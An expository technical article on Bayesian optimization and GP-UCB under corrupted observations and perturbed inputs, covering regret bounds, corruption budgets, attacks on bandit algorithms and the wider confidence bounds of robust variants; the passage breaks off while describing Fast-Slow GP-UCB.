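# Bayesian optimization robust to corrupted observations and adversarially perturbed inputs

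## What Bayesian optimization does and what its guarantees assume

Bayesian optimization searches for the best input of an unknown function when every evaluation is slow or expensive. It fits a statistical model to the evaluations so far and uses the model's uncertainty to choose the next input to evaluate. Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, describe its uses in chemistry, materials science and the tuning of machine-learning systems. A typical materials problem, they write, has between 5 and 15 adjustable variables, and a single experiment can take weeks and cost thousands of dollars, so trying every combination is impractical.

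The method has mathematical guarantees that limit how much a user loses by not knowing the function in advance. They assume that the measurements are uncorrupted and that the user applies exactly the input the search recommends. Theorists, mostly since 2018, have worked out what can still be guaranteed when an adversary falsifies some measurements or shifts the chosen input. The adversary represents the worst that can happen within a stated limit, so a guarantee against it also covers a faulty sensor or a drifting machine whose errors stay within that limit.

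### The loop

A laser that cuts sheet metal can leave a burr, a ragged ridge along the edge. To reduce the burr, Wagner, Nagel and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Bayesian Transfer Learning for Online Machine Parameter Optimization*, tuned the laser's feed rate (how fast it moves), gas pressure and focal position. Each trial used up metal, energy and time, and a camera-based method estimated the height of the burr after each cut. Two of these settings are enough to explain Bayesian optimization, so let x be one pair of feed rate and gas pressure. The function f, whose formula is unknown, gives the true quality f(x) of the resulting edge, with higher values being better.

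In round t, the operator cuts a sample at the setting x_t and gets a reading y_t = f(x_t) + noise, where the noise covers small differences between metal sheets and camera imprecision. The operator adds the reading to the model, and a fixed rule uses the updated model to pick the next setting. The rule has to balance trying settings close to the best ones so far against trying settings with little data nearby, which might produce a better cut. After T rounds, the search stops and recommends a setting. In the demonstration by Wagner and colleagues, the search used data from earlier cutting jobs and reduced the burr from high to barely visible in six rounds.

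### The model

The usual model is a Gaussian process (GP), a probability distribution over functions. At every input x, it gives a predicted value, the posterior mean μ(x), and an uncertainty, the posterior standard deviation σ(x). "Posterior" means after taking the data into account.

A reading at one setting carries information about other settings only through the kernel, a function k(x, x′) that Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, explain as a measure of how similar two inputs are. Three kinds of kernel recur in this literature:

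- The linear kernel, xᵀx′, suits functions whose graph is a straight line or a flat plane.
- The squared exponential (SE) kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2ℓ²), suits very smooth functions. An input has similarity 1 to itself, 0.61 to an input one length-scale ℓ away, and about 0.01 to an input three length-scales away.
- Matérn kernels have an extra parameter ν that sets the smoothness. At ν = 1/2 they allow jagged functions, and as ν grows they approach the SE kernel.

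After t evaluations the posterior is

μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ y_t

σ_t²(x) = k(x, x) − k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ k_t(x)

Here y_t is the column of all readings so far, k_t(x) is the column of similarities between x and each setting already tried, and K_t is the square matrix of similarities among those settings. The matrix inverse in the formulas discounts duplicates, so ten readings at one setting do not count as ten separate pieces of evidence. The regularizer λ is a positive number that represents the assumed noise in the readings (I is the identity matrix), and a larger λ gives each reading less weight. In the second formula, k(x, x) is the variance before any data, and the term after the minus sign is the reduction in variance from the data.

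Suppose the only observation so far is the first cut, at x₁, which gives the reading 0.8. If k(x, x) = 1 and λ = 1, the matrix K_t + λI is the single number 2, so μ(x) = 0.8·k(x, x₁)/2 and σ²(x) = 1 − k(x, x₁)²/2.

| Setting | Similarity to x₁ | μ | σ | μ + 2σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ itself | 1 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 1.81 |
| A nearby setting | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.94 | 2.07 |
| A distant setting | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |

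At x₁ the prediction moves only halfway from its starting value of 0 to the reading, because setting λ = 1 assumes the noise is as large as the prior uncertainty. At the nearby setting the prediction moves a quarter of the way, and at the distant one it stays at 0.

The formula for σ uses the trial locations but not the readings. If someone had entered −0.8 instead of 0.8, every mean in the table would change sign, but every standard deviation would stay the same. The predictions would be wrong at x₁ and its neighbours, and the uncertainty would not reflect the error.

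### Choosing the next point

The last column of the table is an upper confidence bound. In general the confidence bounds are the two curves μ(x) + βσ(x) and μ(x) − βσ(x), with a multiplier β large enough that the true function lies between them with high probability; the table uses β = 2. The standard algorithm, GP-UCB, always evaluates the input with the highest upper bound. Srinivas, Kakade and colleagues (2009), in *Gaussian Process Optimization in the Bandit Setting*, gave it its first regret guarantees. (They write the multiplier as √β, so their β is the square of the one here.)

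GP-UCB would pick the middle of the three settings in the table, a moderate step away from a promising reading. With the false reading of −0.8, the upper bounds would be 1.01, 1.67 and 2.00, and the search would leave the neighbourhood of x₁.

Confidence bounds are useful only if the function stays between them. No finite number of trials can ensure this for an arbitrary function, which might have a narrow spike between two trials. The theory therefore limits the function's complexity. Each kernel has an associated family of functions, its reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), which consists of weighted sums of kernel functions, f = Σ c_i k(·, x_i), and the limits of such sums. The RKHS norm measures a function's complexity, and its square for such a sum is Σ_i Σ_j c_i c_j k(x_i, x_j).

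Suppose f has to equal +1 at one setting and −1 at another. If the two settings have similarity 0, one bump up and one bump down are enough, and the norm is √2, about 1.41. If they have similarity 0.9, the two bumps nearly cancel, so each needs a weight of 10, and the norm rises to 4.47. Sudden changes between similar settings increase the norm, so the RKHS norm bound, which assumes that the norm of f is at most some number B, limits how many of these changes the function can contain.

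Under this assumption, f is a fixed function and the GP is only a tool for estimating it. Srinivas and colleagues also treat the case where f is a random draw from a known GP. Such draws are rougher than the functions in the RKHS, and for kernels like SE and Matérn their RKHS norm is infinite with probability one, so neither case contains the other. Most work on adversaries uses the norm bound.

### Regret and information

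Regret is how far the value of f at a chosen input falls short of its value at the best input, x*. Cumulative regret is the sum over the whole search, R_T = Σ (f(x*) − f(x_t)), while simple regret counts only the final recommendation. A factory that sells every piece it cuts while tuning should care about cumulative regret, but one that tunes on scrap metal should care about simple regret.

The desired guarantee is that R_T grows more slowly than T, so that the average shortfall per round, R_T/T, goes to zero. The best setting tried is at least as good as the average one, so its value approaches the optimum too. If R_T = 5√T, the average shortfall is 0.5 after 100 rounds and 0.05 after 10,000. If the search is stuck at a setting whose value is 0.3 below the best, R_T = 0.3T and the average shortfall stays at 0.3.

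How fast R_T grows depends on how much there is to learn about f, and the maximum information gain γ_T measures this. It is the most that T noisy evaluations can reveal about the function under a given kernel:

γ_T = max ½ ln det(I + K_T/λ),

where the maximum runs over all choices of T inputs. With k(x, x) = λ = 1, one evaluation is worth ½ ln 2, about 0.35. Evaluating a single input T times is worth only ½ ln(1 + T), since repeats mostly confirm what the first few showed, while T wholly unrelated inputs would be worth 0.35T.

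The usual kernels fall between these extremes. For the linear kernel with d settings, γ_T grows like d log T. *A General Ω̃(√(Tγ_T)) Lower Bound for Kernel Bandits* (Ma and Scarlett, 2026) reports the recent sharp rates of (log T)^(d+1)/(log log T)^d for the SE kernel and T^(d/(2ν+d)) for the Matérn kernel. Smooth functions can be learned from fewer observations than rough ones.

### Why GP-UCB works

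The standard proof has three steps, and most robust algorithms modify one of them.

The first is to show that the confidence bounds hold: with probability at least 1 − δ, the true f(x) lies within β_t σ_{t−1}(x) of μ_{t−1}(x) at every input and in every round. Bogunovic, Krause and Scarlett (2020), in *Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization*, use the multiplier

β_t = B + (R/√λ) √(2(γ_{t−1} + ln(1/δ))),

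where R is the standard deviation of the noise. The B pays for the shape of the function. Kanagawa and colleagues show that, without noise, σ(x) is exactly the largest error the prediction can make at x on any function of norm 1, so a function of norm B can be off by Bσ(x). The second term pays for the noise.

The next step bounds the regret of a single round, f(x*) − f(x_t). The best value f(x*) is at most the upper bound at x*, which is no higher than the upper bound at x_t because GP-UCB chooses the input with the highest upper bound. Since f(x_t) is at least the lower bound at x_t, the regret is at most the gap between the two bounds there, which is 2β_t σ_{t−1}(x_t). The regret can therefore be large only at an input where the model is uncertain, and evaluating that input reduces the uncertainty.

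The last step adds up the widths. The information from the T evaluations is ½ Σ ln(1 + σ²_{t−1}(x_t)/λ), which is at most γ_T by definition. With λ = 1, the sum of the σ² is therefore at most 2γ_T/ln 2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum of the σ is at most √(2Tγ_T/ln 2), which is of order √(Tγ_T). Multiplying by 2β_T gives the bound on R_T.

The multiplier β_T increases this total somewhat. For a random draw from a known GP, β_T grows only logarithmically, so the total stays near √(Tγ_T). Under the norm bound, β_T itself contains √γ_T, so the total becomes γ_T√T. With two settings and a Matérn kernel with ν = 5/2, the total grows as T^0.64 in the first case and T^0.79 in the second. For rougher functions or more settings, the norm-based bound can become empty because γ_T√T grows at least as fast as T. Ma, Chen and Scarlett (2026) point out in *Batched Kernelized Bandits* that this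 often happens under a Matérn kernel. By the current rate for γ_T, it happens whenever d is at least 2ν.

Other algorithms avoid the extra factor. SupKernelUCB, which Valko and colleagues published in 2013, was the first to reach √(Tγ_T) up to logarithmic factors. Ma and Scarlett have now proved that this is nearly optimal, since for every non-constant continuous kernel on a compact (closed and bounded) domain, no algorithm has worst-case regret of smaller order than √(Tγ_T/log T). The corresponding best known upper bound on simple regret is of order √(γ_T/T), according to *Tighter Regret Lower Bound for Gaussian Process Bandits with Squared Exponential Kernel* (2026).

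It is less clear whether plain GP-UCB can do as well under the norm bound. Hu and Simchi-Levi (2026) constructed a kernel and a sequence of trials in *Tight Sequential Confidence Intervals for Online Kernel Regression* for which the √γ_T in the multiplier is unavoidable, so a sharper confidence bound that works for all kernels cannot close the gap. The question is still open for the SE and Matérn kernels. In the random-draw setting, however, Iwazaki (2025) proved in *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* that GP-UCB has regret of about √T when the Matérn kernel is smooth enough.

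### Two ways for the assumptions to fail

The first step of the proof uses nearly all of its assumptions. Hu and Simchi-Levi state the usual conditions: the kernel is known, the norm of f is at most B, and the errors in the readings are random, zero on average, independent from round to round and rarely much larger than R. The second and third steps assume nothing about the errors and work with any valid confidence bounds.

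It matters that the errors average to zero, because such errors cancel over repeated measurements. If we cut n samples at one setting, with λ = 1, σ there falls to 1/√(n + 1), and the random error in the mean shrinks at about the same rate. If every reading is too low by 0.3, that error does not cancel, and the confidence bounds narrow around the wrong value.

The definition of simple regret also assumes that someone will use exactly the point the search recommends, because it scores the search by the value of f at that point.

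An observation is corrupted when its recorded value is false. In the workshop, somebody might tamper with the camera's readings, or a smudge on the lens might distort them. Bogunovic and colleagues illustrate the effect on a function with one best peak and one lesser peak. Their adversary lowers every reading near the best peak by a third of that peak's height, until the reductions reach a fixed total of 3.5. GP-UCB discards the region of the best peak early on and keeps sampling around the lesser one, so its regret grows in proportion to T, even though the readings around the lesser peak are uncorrupted. The kernel makes the problem worse because the model uses each reading, true or false, to predict the results of similar cuts.

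Perturbation is a shift in the input. The readings are uncorrupted, but something changes the setting after the search has recommended it. For example, an operator dials in the right gas pressure and a worn valve delivers slightly less. *Adversarially Robust Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Bogunovic, Jegelka and colleagues, 2018) also gives less literal cases, such as a robot tuned in simulation or a recommendation that goes stale as the underlying function changes. Its example is a function with a tall, narrow peak and a lower, broader one, where an adversary can move the final point by up to 0.06. After 20 rounds, GP-UCB picks a point near the top of the narrow peak. This is almost perfect by the ordinary measure, which ignores shifts, but a small shift lowers the value so much that the broad peak would have been the better choice. GP-UCB had good data, and more would not have helped,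 because it searches for the highest point without accounting for shifts.

AI developers often train their systems against a reward model, which is fitted to human comparisons and scores the systems' outputs. Some of those comparisons are mislabeled. Can we treat the wrong labels as observations with a bounded amount of corruption, so that guarantees of this kind carry over to reward models?

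## How an adversary can corrupt observations, and what it costs to mislead the search

Under corruption, the model receives the reading ỹ_t = f(x_t) + noise + c_t, and an adversary chooses the last term. An adversary free to choose any c_t in every round could leave the readings with no information about f at all. The theory therefore gives the adversary a corruption budget C, an upper limit on the summed absolute size of the falsifications. The budget has the same units as f. If edge quality runs from 0 to 1, C = 3 pays for ten readings that are off by 0.3, or for three hundred that are off by 0.01. (*Robust Bayesian Optimisation with Unbounded Corruptions* (2025) instead limits the number of false readings and lets each be wrong by any amount.)

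Regret is still calculated from the true values of f, since a falsified camera reading does not change the metal. Using the corrupted values instead would make little difference. *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that the regret would change by at most 2C, because the falsifications can shift the total for the best option and the total for the chosen options by at most C each.

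### What the adversary knows, and when

In the 2020 model of Bogunovic and colleagues, each round has three steps. First the learner, meaning whoever or whatever runs the search, settles on a probability distribution over inputs. The adversary then decides how much to falsify the reading at every possible input, which gives a whole function c_t(x). Finally the learner draws x_t from the distribution and receives the reading. The budget counts the largest falsification at any input, whether or not the learner draws that input:

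Σ_t max_x |c_t(x)| ≤ C.

When choosing c_t, this adversary knows the true function f, all earlier inputs and readings, and the learner's distribution for the current round. The adversary represents the worst case, so it is assumed to know f, which the learner is still trying to find.

An adversary who has to commit before the random draw is called weak. A strong adversary sees x_t first and pays only for the falsification actually applied, so the budget becomes

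Σ_t |c_t| ≤ C.

Bogunovic, Li and colleagues (2022), in *A Robust Phased Elimination Algorithm for Corruption-Tolerant Gaussian Process Bandits*, use this second version.

The difference between a weak and a strong adversary can be large. Suppose the learner tries some setting with probability 1% in each round, and the adversary wants to lower its readings by 0.5 with a total budget of 5. A weak adversary uses 0.5 of the budget every round, whether or not the learner tries that setting. Its budget runs out after ten rounds, with about a 10% chance that it has falsified any reading. A strong adversary uses its budget only when the learner tries the setting, so it falsifies the first ten readings, which takes about 1,000 rounds.

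Some randomized algorithms make this worse because they divide each reading by the probability of drawing its input, which gives rarely tried options a fair estimate. A reading drawn with probability 1% is then multiplied by 100, and so is any falsification in it. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (Di and Gu, 2026) describes how a strong adversary exploits this by leaving most rounds alone and corrupting only the rare draws. A weak adversary gains nothing on average from the large weight, because the small probability of the draw cancels it.

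The two kinds of adversary differ in when they act and in which corruptions count toward their corruption budget. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (Liu, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2024) showed that these two differences are equivalent. A strong adversary, which acts after the input is drawn, could choose a corruption for every input in advance and then apply only the one for the input drawn. This is the same as acting first and having only that corruption count toward the budget.

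GP-UCB is deterministic, so anyone with the same data and settings can compute its next input. A weak adversary therefore knows x_t, just as a strong one does, and can set c_t(x) to zero at every other input. The largest corruption at any input is then the one applied, so the two budgets are the same for any deterministic algorithm.

Randomization can reduce the regret that corruption causes. For linear functions of d variables, Liu and colleagues gave a randomized algorithm whose regret from corruption grows as √d·C under the weak budget, and proved that no deterministic algorithm can do better than d·C. With 100 variables, that is a tenfold difference for the same C.

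Restrictions on how the adversary corrupts readings can matter more than its budget. Bogunovic and colleagues point to a 2021 result by Kirschner and Krause, whose adversary can falsify every reading by up to a constant, so the total corruption can grow in proportion to T, but the falsification cannot depend on the chosen input. Under that restriction, an algorithm that compares inputs in pairs still has regret close to the uncorrupted rate.

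### Origins in finite-arm bandits

The budget comes from a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit. It has K options, called arms after the levers of slot machines. Each pull of an arm returns a random reward that gives no information about the other arms.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, introduced the budget for settings where most of the data is uncorrupted. In one of their examples, click fraud, a bot repeatedly runs searches that bring up a certain ad and never clicks on it, so that the ad looks unpopular and a competitor's ad replaces it. In another, which involves no malice, construction next door makes a restaurant temporarily less pleasant and its reviews suffer. Their adversary is weak, and C is the sum over rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward.

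Standard algorithms are fragile because most of their decisions rest on a few early observations. An elimination algorithm pulls all the arms in turn and drops an arm once its confidence interval lies wholly below another's. An adversary can get the best arm dropped by falsifying only the first rounds, whose number grows like log T. The algorithm never pulls that arm again, so later observations can't correct the mistake.

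The algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues limits the damage, but its regret bound is roughly the uncorrupted bound multiplied by KC, the number of arms times the corruption budget. *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) gives an algorithm whose bound is the uncorrupted one plus a multiple of KC. This algorithm occasionally pulls arms that seem bad instead of dropping them for good. Ignoring K and the constants, an uncorrupted regret of 1,000 and a budget of 50 would give 50,000 under the first bound and 1,050 under the second.

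*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) studies an attacker who sees each pull and its reward, and who alters rewards so that the learner pulls one inferior target arm in nearly every round. Raising the target's rewards requires a large total change, because the attacker must alter the reward at every pull of the target, which means nearly every round if the attack succeeds. Raising them by 0.3 over 10,000 rounds adds up to almost 3,000. If the attacker lowers the rewards of the other arms instead, it only has to alter a reward when the learner pulls one of those arms. A good bandit algorithm soon stops pulling arms that look inferior, so the total change over T rounds grows only like log T. Jun and colleagues achieved this against two standard algorithms without knowing the arms' true averages in advance.

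One of the two was UCB, the finite-arm relative of GP-UCB, which pulls the arm with the highest value of average reward + 3σ√(log T/N), where T is the number of rounds, N counts the pulls of that arm and σ measures the noise in the rewards. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) describes a simple attack for a known T. On the first pull of each rival arm, the attacker lowers the reward until it trails the target's by a little more than 3σ√(log T). The uncertainty bonus is then too small to lift that arm above the target, so UCB is unlikely to pull it again. With σ = 0.1, this margin is 0.91 for 10,000 rounds and 1.29 for 100 million, so the attacker needs a margin only about 40% larger to mislead a search ten thousand times as long.

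Zuo extended the attack to the case where T is unknown and proved that any attack on UCB has a cost of at least order √(log T). The attack cost is higher for ε-greedy, a randomized algorithm, and must grow like log T. Because ε-greedy occasionally pulls a random arm, it keeps returning to the rival arms however poor their past rewards, and the attacker must falsify the rewards from those pulls too.

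These attacks lower the rivals' rewards, but when rewards have a fixed minimum and the target's average is already close to it, the rivals cannot be made to look much worse than the target. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) studies this case for attackers who plant fake records in the data a bandit starts from. Raising the target's average by h costs about a·h, and suppressing the rivals then costs about b/h², for constants a and b. The total is smallest when the first cost is twice the second, so in the lowest-cost attack on UCB, two thirds of the cost comes from raising the target's average. The paper compares this with sellers who buy positive reviews for their own products.

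### How GP-UCB loses the best peak

GP-UCB has the same weakness, as an example with two settings shows. Their true qualities are 0.9 and 0.75, their similarity is 0, and there is no noise. We set λ = 0.01 and β = 2. After n readings with average ȳ at one setting, the posterior formulas reduce to μ = nȳ/(n + λ) and σ² = λ/(n + λ).

Before any data, both upper bounds are 2, so GP-UCB tries each setting once. The adversary lowers every reading at the better setting from 0.9 to 0.6. After one false reading, the upper bound there is 0.79. GP-UCB then samples the other setting for about twenty rounds, until that setting's upper bound also falls to 0.79, and returns to the better one. The second false reading lowers the better setting's upper bound to 0.74. The other setting's upper bound never falls below its true value of 0.75, so GP-UCB samples that setting for the rest of the search. The adversary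 has changed the readings by a total of 0.6, and the learner loses 0.15 in every later round, or about 150 over 1,000 rounds.

In theory, the multiplier β grows slowly over the rounds, which raises the upper bound at the abandoned setting until the search eventually takes another reading there. An adversary with budget left can falsify that reading too.

The 2020 illustration by Bogunovic and colleagues works the same way over a continuous range of inputs, with a best peak and a lesser peak. If the best peak had height 1, the budget of 3.5 would allow ten false readings. The example runs for 50 rounds, so most of them come after the adversary has used up the budget. New readings near the best peak would then be true, but GP-UCB takes none. A version with wider confidence bounds kept sampling near the best peak until the budget was used up, and then found the true maximum.

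In a GP, the kernel carries the effect of a false reading to nearby inputs, whereas in a multi-armed bandit the adversary has to falsify each arm's readings separately. With an SE kernel and λ = 0.01, a single reading that is too low by 0.3 lowers the prediction by 0.30 at that input, by 0.18 one length-scale away and by 0.04 two length-scales away. It also reduces the uncertainty at all of these inputs, exactly as a true reading would. GP-UCB may therefore stop searching a whole neighbourhood after a few false readings, including inputs it has never tried.

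Similarity between inputs can also help the learner. If the adversary falsifies one reading but not its neighbours, the true readings nearby pull the prediction back towards the correct value. An adversary who wants to hide a peak therefore has to lower the readings around it too, as in the illustration.

### Substituting a different function

An adversary can keep false readings consistent with one another by taking them all from a second function. Han and Scarlett (2022) built their attacks on this idea in *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits*. The attacker picks a target region and a function f̃ whose maximum lies in that region. Whenever the learner evaluates x_t, the attacker adds c_t = f̃(x_t) − f(x_t), so the learner gets the reading that an uncorrupted measurement of f̃ would have given. Inside the region, f̃ equals f, so the attacker adds no corruption.

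They proposed three main ways to construct f̃:

- Subtraction lowers f with smooth bumps placed over the peaks outside the target region. The attacker has to know f well enough to position the bumps, which becomes difficult with more than two variables.
- Clipping caps every value outside the region at a level Δ below the best value inside it. This also requires knowledge of f, but it is easy to carry out.
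- Aggressive subtraction lowers everything outside the region by one fixed amount. The attacker needs no detailed knowledge of f, only an amount large enough to bring the highest outside peak below the best value inside.

The table applies two of them to four settings, with clipping at Δ = 0.2 and aggressive subtraction of 0.5.

| Setting | True value | After clipping | After aggressive subtraction |
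|---|---|---|---|
| Best setting overall, outside the region | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Second peak, outside the region | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Poor setting, outside the region | 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| Best setting inside the region | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Clipping and aggressive subtraction both make the setting worth 0.6 look optimal. Clipping uses none of the corruption budget at the poor setting, while aggressive subtraction uses 0.5 each time the search samples outside the region.

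Han and Scarlett proved that a limited corruption budget is enough under three conditions. Every input where f̃ is within Δ of its maximum must lie in the target region, and f̃ must equal the true function at those inputs. The two functions may differ by at most B₀ at any input. And f̃ must satisfy the norm bound B, so that the algorithm's guarantees cover it. Suppose that, without an adversary, the algorithm chooses at most N₀ inputs that fall short of the best by more than Δ. Then, with high probability, the attack succeeds with total corruption of at most B₀N₀, and all but a vanishing fraction of the T evaluations land in the target region.

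The proof is short. While the attack lasts, the algorithm receives ordinary observations of f̃, so its usual guarantee applies to f̃. It therefore makes at most N₀ choices that are poor under f̃, and each requires at most B₀ of corruption from the attacker. Every other choice lies in the target region and requires no corruption.

For GP-UCB, the width argument behind its regret bound gives N₀. A choice can fall short by more than Δ only if 2βσ > Δ, which means σ² > Δ²/(4β²). With λ = 1, the σ² values of N such choices sum to at most 2γ_N/ln 2, so N is at most about 11.5·β²γ_N/Δ². For a smooth enough Matérn kernel, this limit grows slowly with T, for example like √T or T^0.1. If N₀ is 100 in a search of 10,000 rounds and B₀ = 0.5, a budget of 50 diverts at least 9,900 evaluations into the target region. If the best value there is 0.3 below the true optimum, the regret is at least 2,970.

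The theorem implies that an adversary needs a smaller budget to mislead an algorithm with a better guarantee on uncorrupted data. Han and Scarlett show this with an elimination algorithm that always evaluates the most uncertain input among those that could still be the best. It selects fewer poor inputs than GP-UCB, and for smooth enough functions, the budget sufficient to mislead it does not depend on T. Elimination is also easier to damage permanently, since it can discard the true optimum.

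The theorem's conditions are sufficient but not necessary for an attack to succeed. Clipping can violate the norm bound because it creates sharp corners, yet it was usually the most efficient attack in the experiments. The theorem is also of little use when f keeps rising past the edge of the target region. The region then contains no peak, and an adversary cannot create one by smoothly changing the values outside the region without also altering observations inside it.

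Han and Scarlett attacked GP-UCB on standard test functions with one to six variables and on a simulated robot that pushes an object towards a goal. Each search lasted 100 or 250 rounds, and each attack ran 300 times per function, with 30 strengths and 10 starting conditions. They measured the cost of an attack as the sum of all falsifications divided by the difference between the function's highest and lowest values. For most functions, some successful attack had a cost of around 1 or less, so its falsifications over the whole search added up to at most about the error in a single reading that reports the lowest value at the best input.

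Attacks that changed the function too little could be ineffective and still require a lot of corruption. With Δ = 0, clipping leaves the outside peaks level with the best value in the target region, so GP-UCB keeps returning to them and the attacker has to keep corrupting observations. A larger Δ lowers those peaks further, which steers GP-UCB away from them. Clipping also did less well on a bowl-shaped function with a single maximum, probably because it left a wide plateau that GP-UCB took a long time to explore. Aggressive subtraction preserved the slope of the bowl and needed less corruption there.

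Longer searches make the imbalance clearer. In 2022, Bogunovic and colleagues ran GP-UCB for 50,000 rounds on a synthetic function with 100 possible inputs, against an adversary with a budget of 50, an average of 0.001 per reading, or a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation. Clipping and aggressive subtraction both made the regret grow in proportion to T, as did an attack that reported −1 whenever GP-UCB chose one of the three or five best inputs. Only the attack on the best inputs had this effect on the robot task, where the budget was 100. Reversing the sign of the readings until the budget ran out failed on both tasks. A version of GP-UCB with confidence bounds widened in proportion to C withstood all these attacks.

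## Wider confidence bounds for a known or unknown corruption budget

The version of GP-UCB that withstood these attacks differs from the original only in that it multiplies the standard deviation by a larger number. Bogunovic and colleagues worked out in 2020 how much larger this number has to be, starting from a limit on how far an adversary with budget C can move the posterior mean.

### How far corruption moves the prediction

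The posterior mean is a weighted sum of the readings, so we can separate out the contribution of the falsifications. Let c be the column of all falsifications so far and μ̃_t(x) the mean that the learner calculates. Let μ_t(x) be the mean that the uncorrupted readings at the same settings would have given. Then

μ̃_t(x) − μ_t(x) = k_t(x)ᵀ (K_t + λI)⁻¹ c.

The central lemma of the 2020 paper limits this shift at every input:

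|μ̃_t(x) − μ_t(x)| ≤ (C/√λ) σ_t(x).

To prove it, write the kernel as an inner product of feature vectors, k(x, x′) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x′). (The vectors may have infinitely many entries.) Stack the feature vectors of the settings tried so far as the rows of a matrix Φ, so that K_t = ΦΦᵀ and k_t(x) = Φφ(x). With M = ΦᵀΦ + λI, some matrix algebra turns the shift and the variance into

shift = φ(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ Φᵀc and σ_t²(x) = λ φ(x)ᵀ M⁻¹ φ(x).

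The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality says that an inner product is at most the product of the two vectors' lengths. Applied to M^(−1/2)φ(x) and M^(−1/2)Φᵀc, it gives

|shift| ≤ √(φ(x)ᵀM⁻¹φ(x)) · √(cᵀ K_t(K_t + λI)⁻¹ c).

The first factor is σ_t(x)/√λ. The second contains the matrix K_t(K_t + λI)⁻¹, whose eigenvalues have the form κ/(κ + λ), where κ ≥ 0 is an eigenvalue of K_t. These are all below 1, so the second factor is at most the Euclidean norm ‖c‖ = √(Σ c_i²), and ‖c‖ ≤ Σ |c_i| ≤ C.

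We can check the lemma on the single observation from the first table, with prior variance 1 and λ = 1. Suppose the adversary raises that reading by 0.6.

| Setting | Similarity to x₁ | Actual shift | σ | Shift the lemma allows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ itself | 1 | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
| A nearby setting | 0.5 | 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| A distant setting | 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |

The lemma is loosest far from the data, where the false reading has no effect but σ is large.

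The proof uses only the Euclidean norm of c, and replacing this norm by C can make the bound much looser. Suppose the learner takes 100 readings at one setting and the adversary lowers each by 0.03, for a total of 3. The mean falls by 0.0297. With C = 3, the lemma bounds the shift by 0.30, but the Euclidean norm of c is only 0.3, which gives a bound of 0.0299. The difference matters most when every reading is slightly wrong, because T errors of size ε add up to εT while their Euclidean norm is ε√T.

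The shift also depends on λ. A falsification of 0.6 in a single reading moves the mean at that point by 0.59 if λ = 0.01, by 0.30 if λ = 1 and by 0.06 if λ = 9. A large λ therefore reduces the effect of false readings, but it also slows learning from true ones. Bogunovic and colleagues set λ = 1 in their regret bounds for mathematical convenience.

### GP-UCB with a known budget

The true function lies within β_t standard deviations of μ_t with high probability, and μ_t lies within C/√λ standard deviations of μ̃_t. If the learner knows C, it can add the two together and evaluate the input with the highest value of

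μ̃_{t−1}(x) + (β_t + C/√λ) σ_{t−1}(x).

The wider bounds contain the true function whatever the adversary does within its budget, so the upper bound at the true maximum x* never falls below f(x*). Once the learner has sampled a poorer input often enough, the upper bound there falls below f(x*), and the learner samples elsewhere. It may still go a while without sampling x*, but it cannot settle permanently on a poorer input the way ordinary GP-UCB does.

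In the earlier example with two unrelated settings, two false readings left ordinary GP-UCB stuck at the worse setting, with a regret of about 150 over 1,000 rounds. The falsifications added up to C = 0.6 and λ was 0.01, so a learner who knows C raises the multiplier from 2 to 2 + C/√λ = 2 + 0.6/0.1 = 8. After the same two false readings, the upper bound at the better setting is 1.16, well above its true value of 0.9. The search soon returns to that setting and samples the worse one only 21 times in 1,000 rounds, for a regret of about 3.

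The rest of the regret proof needs only valid bounds, so it carries over with the larger multiplier. For λ = 1 the result is

R_T = O( C√(Tγ_T) + B√(Tγ_T) + γ_T√T ),

leaving out the dependence on the failure probability δ. The last two terms are the ordinary regret of GP-UCB. The first is the cost of corruption, and in it C multiplies √(Tγ_T).

The regret bound grows quickly with C. With the constants from the width argument, its first term is about 3.4·C√(Tγ_T). For T = 10,000 and γ_T = 20, each unit of budget adds about 1,500 to the bound. If f ranges from 0 to 1, regret cannot exceed 10,000, so the bound gives no information once C reaches about 7. In general, the bound is useful only when C is small compared with √(T/γ_T).

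A similar bound holds for simple regret when the learner recommends the input whose lower confidence bound was highest when the learner chose it. Simple regret is then at most Δ after a number of rounds proportional to γ_T(β_T + C)²/Δ², so when C is much larger than β_T, doubling the corruption budget roughly quadruples the number of rounds.

The algorithm widens its bounds whether or not anyone falsifies a reading. In the example with two settings, ordinary GP-UCB samples the worse setting twice in 1,000 uncorrupted rounds. The widened version samples it 21 times, as many as under attack, so its regret is about ten times higher.

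Other limits on the adversary lead to the same kind of widening. Ezzerg, Bogunovic and Knoblauch (2025) let the adversary falsify T_c readings by any amount. They first reduce the weight of suspicious readings, then add a term proportional to √T_c to the multiplier.

### Fast-Slow GP-UCB

Bogunovic and colleagues designed Fast-Slow GP-UCB for a user who knows that any corruption will total at most C but thinks there may well be none. They wanted nearly ordinary regret in an uncorrupted search and protection in a corrupted one. They adapted the idea from the finite-arm algorithm of Lykouris and colleagues.

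The algorithm runs two learners, each with its own model and its own data. The fast learner uses the ordinary multiplier β. The slow learner uses a larger one, but its width does not depend on C. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm picks the slow learner with probability 1/C and the fast learner otherwise. (If C is below 1, it always picks the slow one.)
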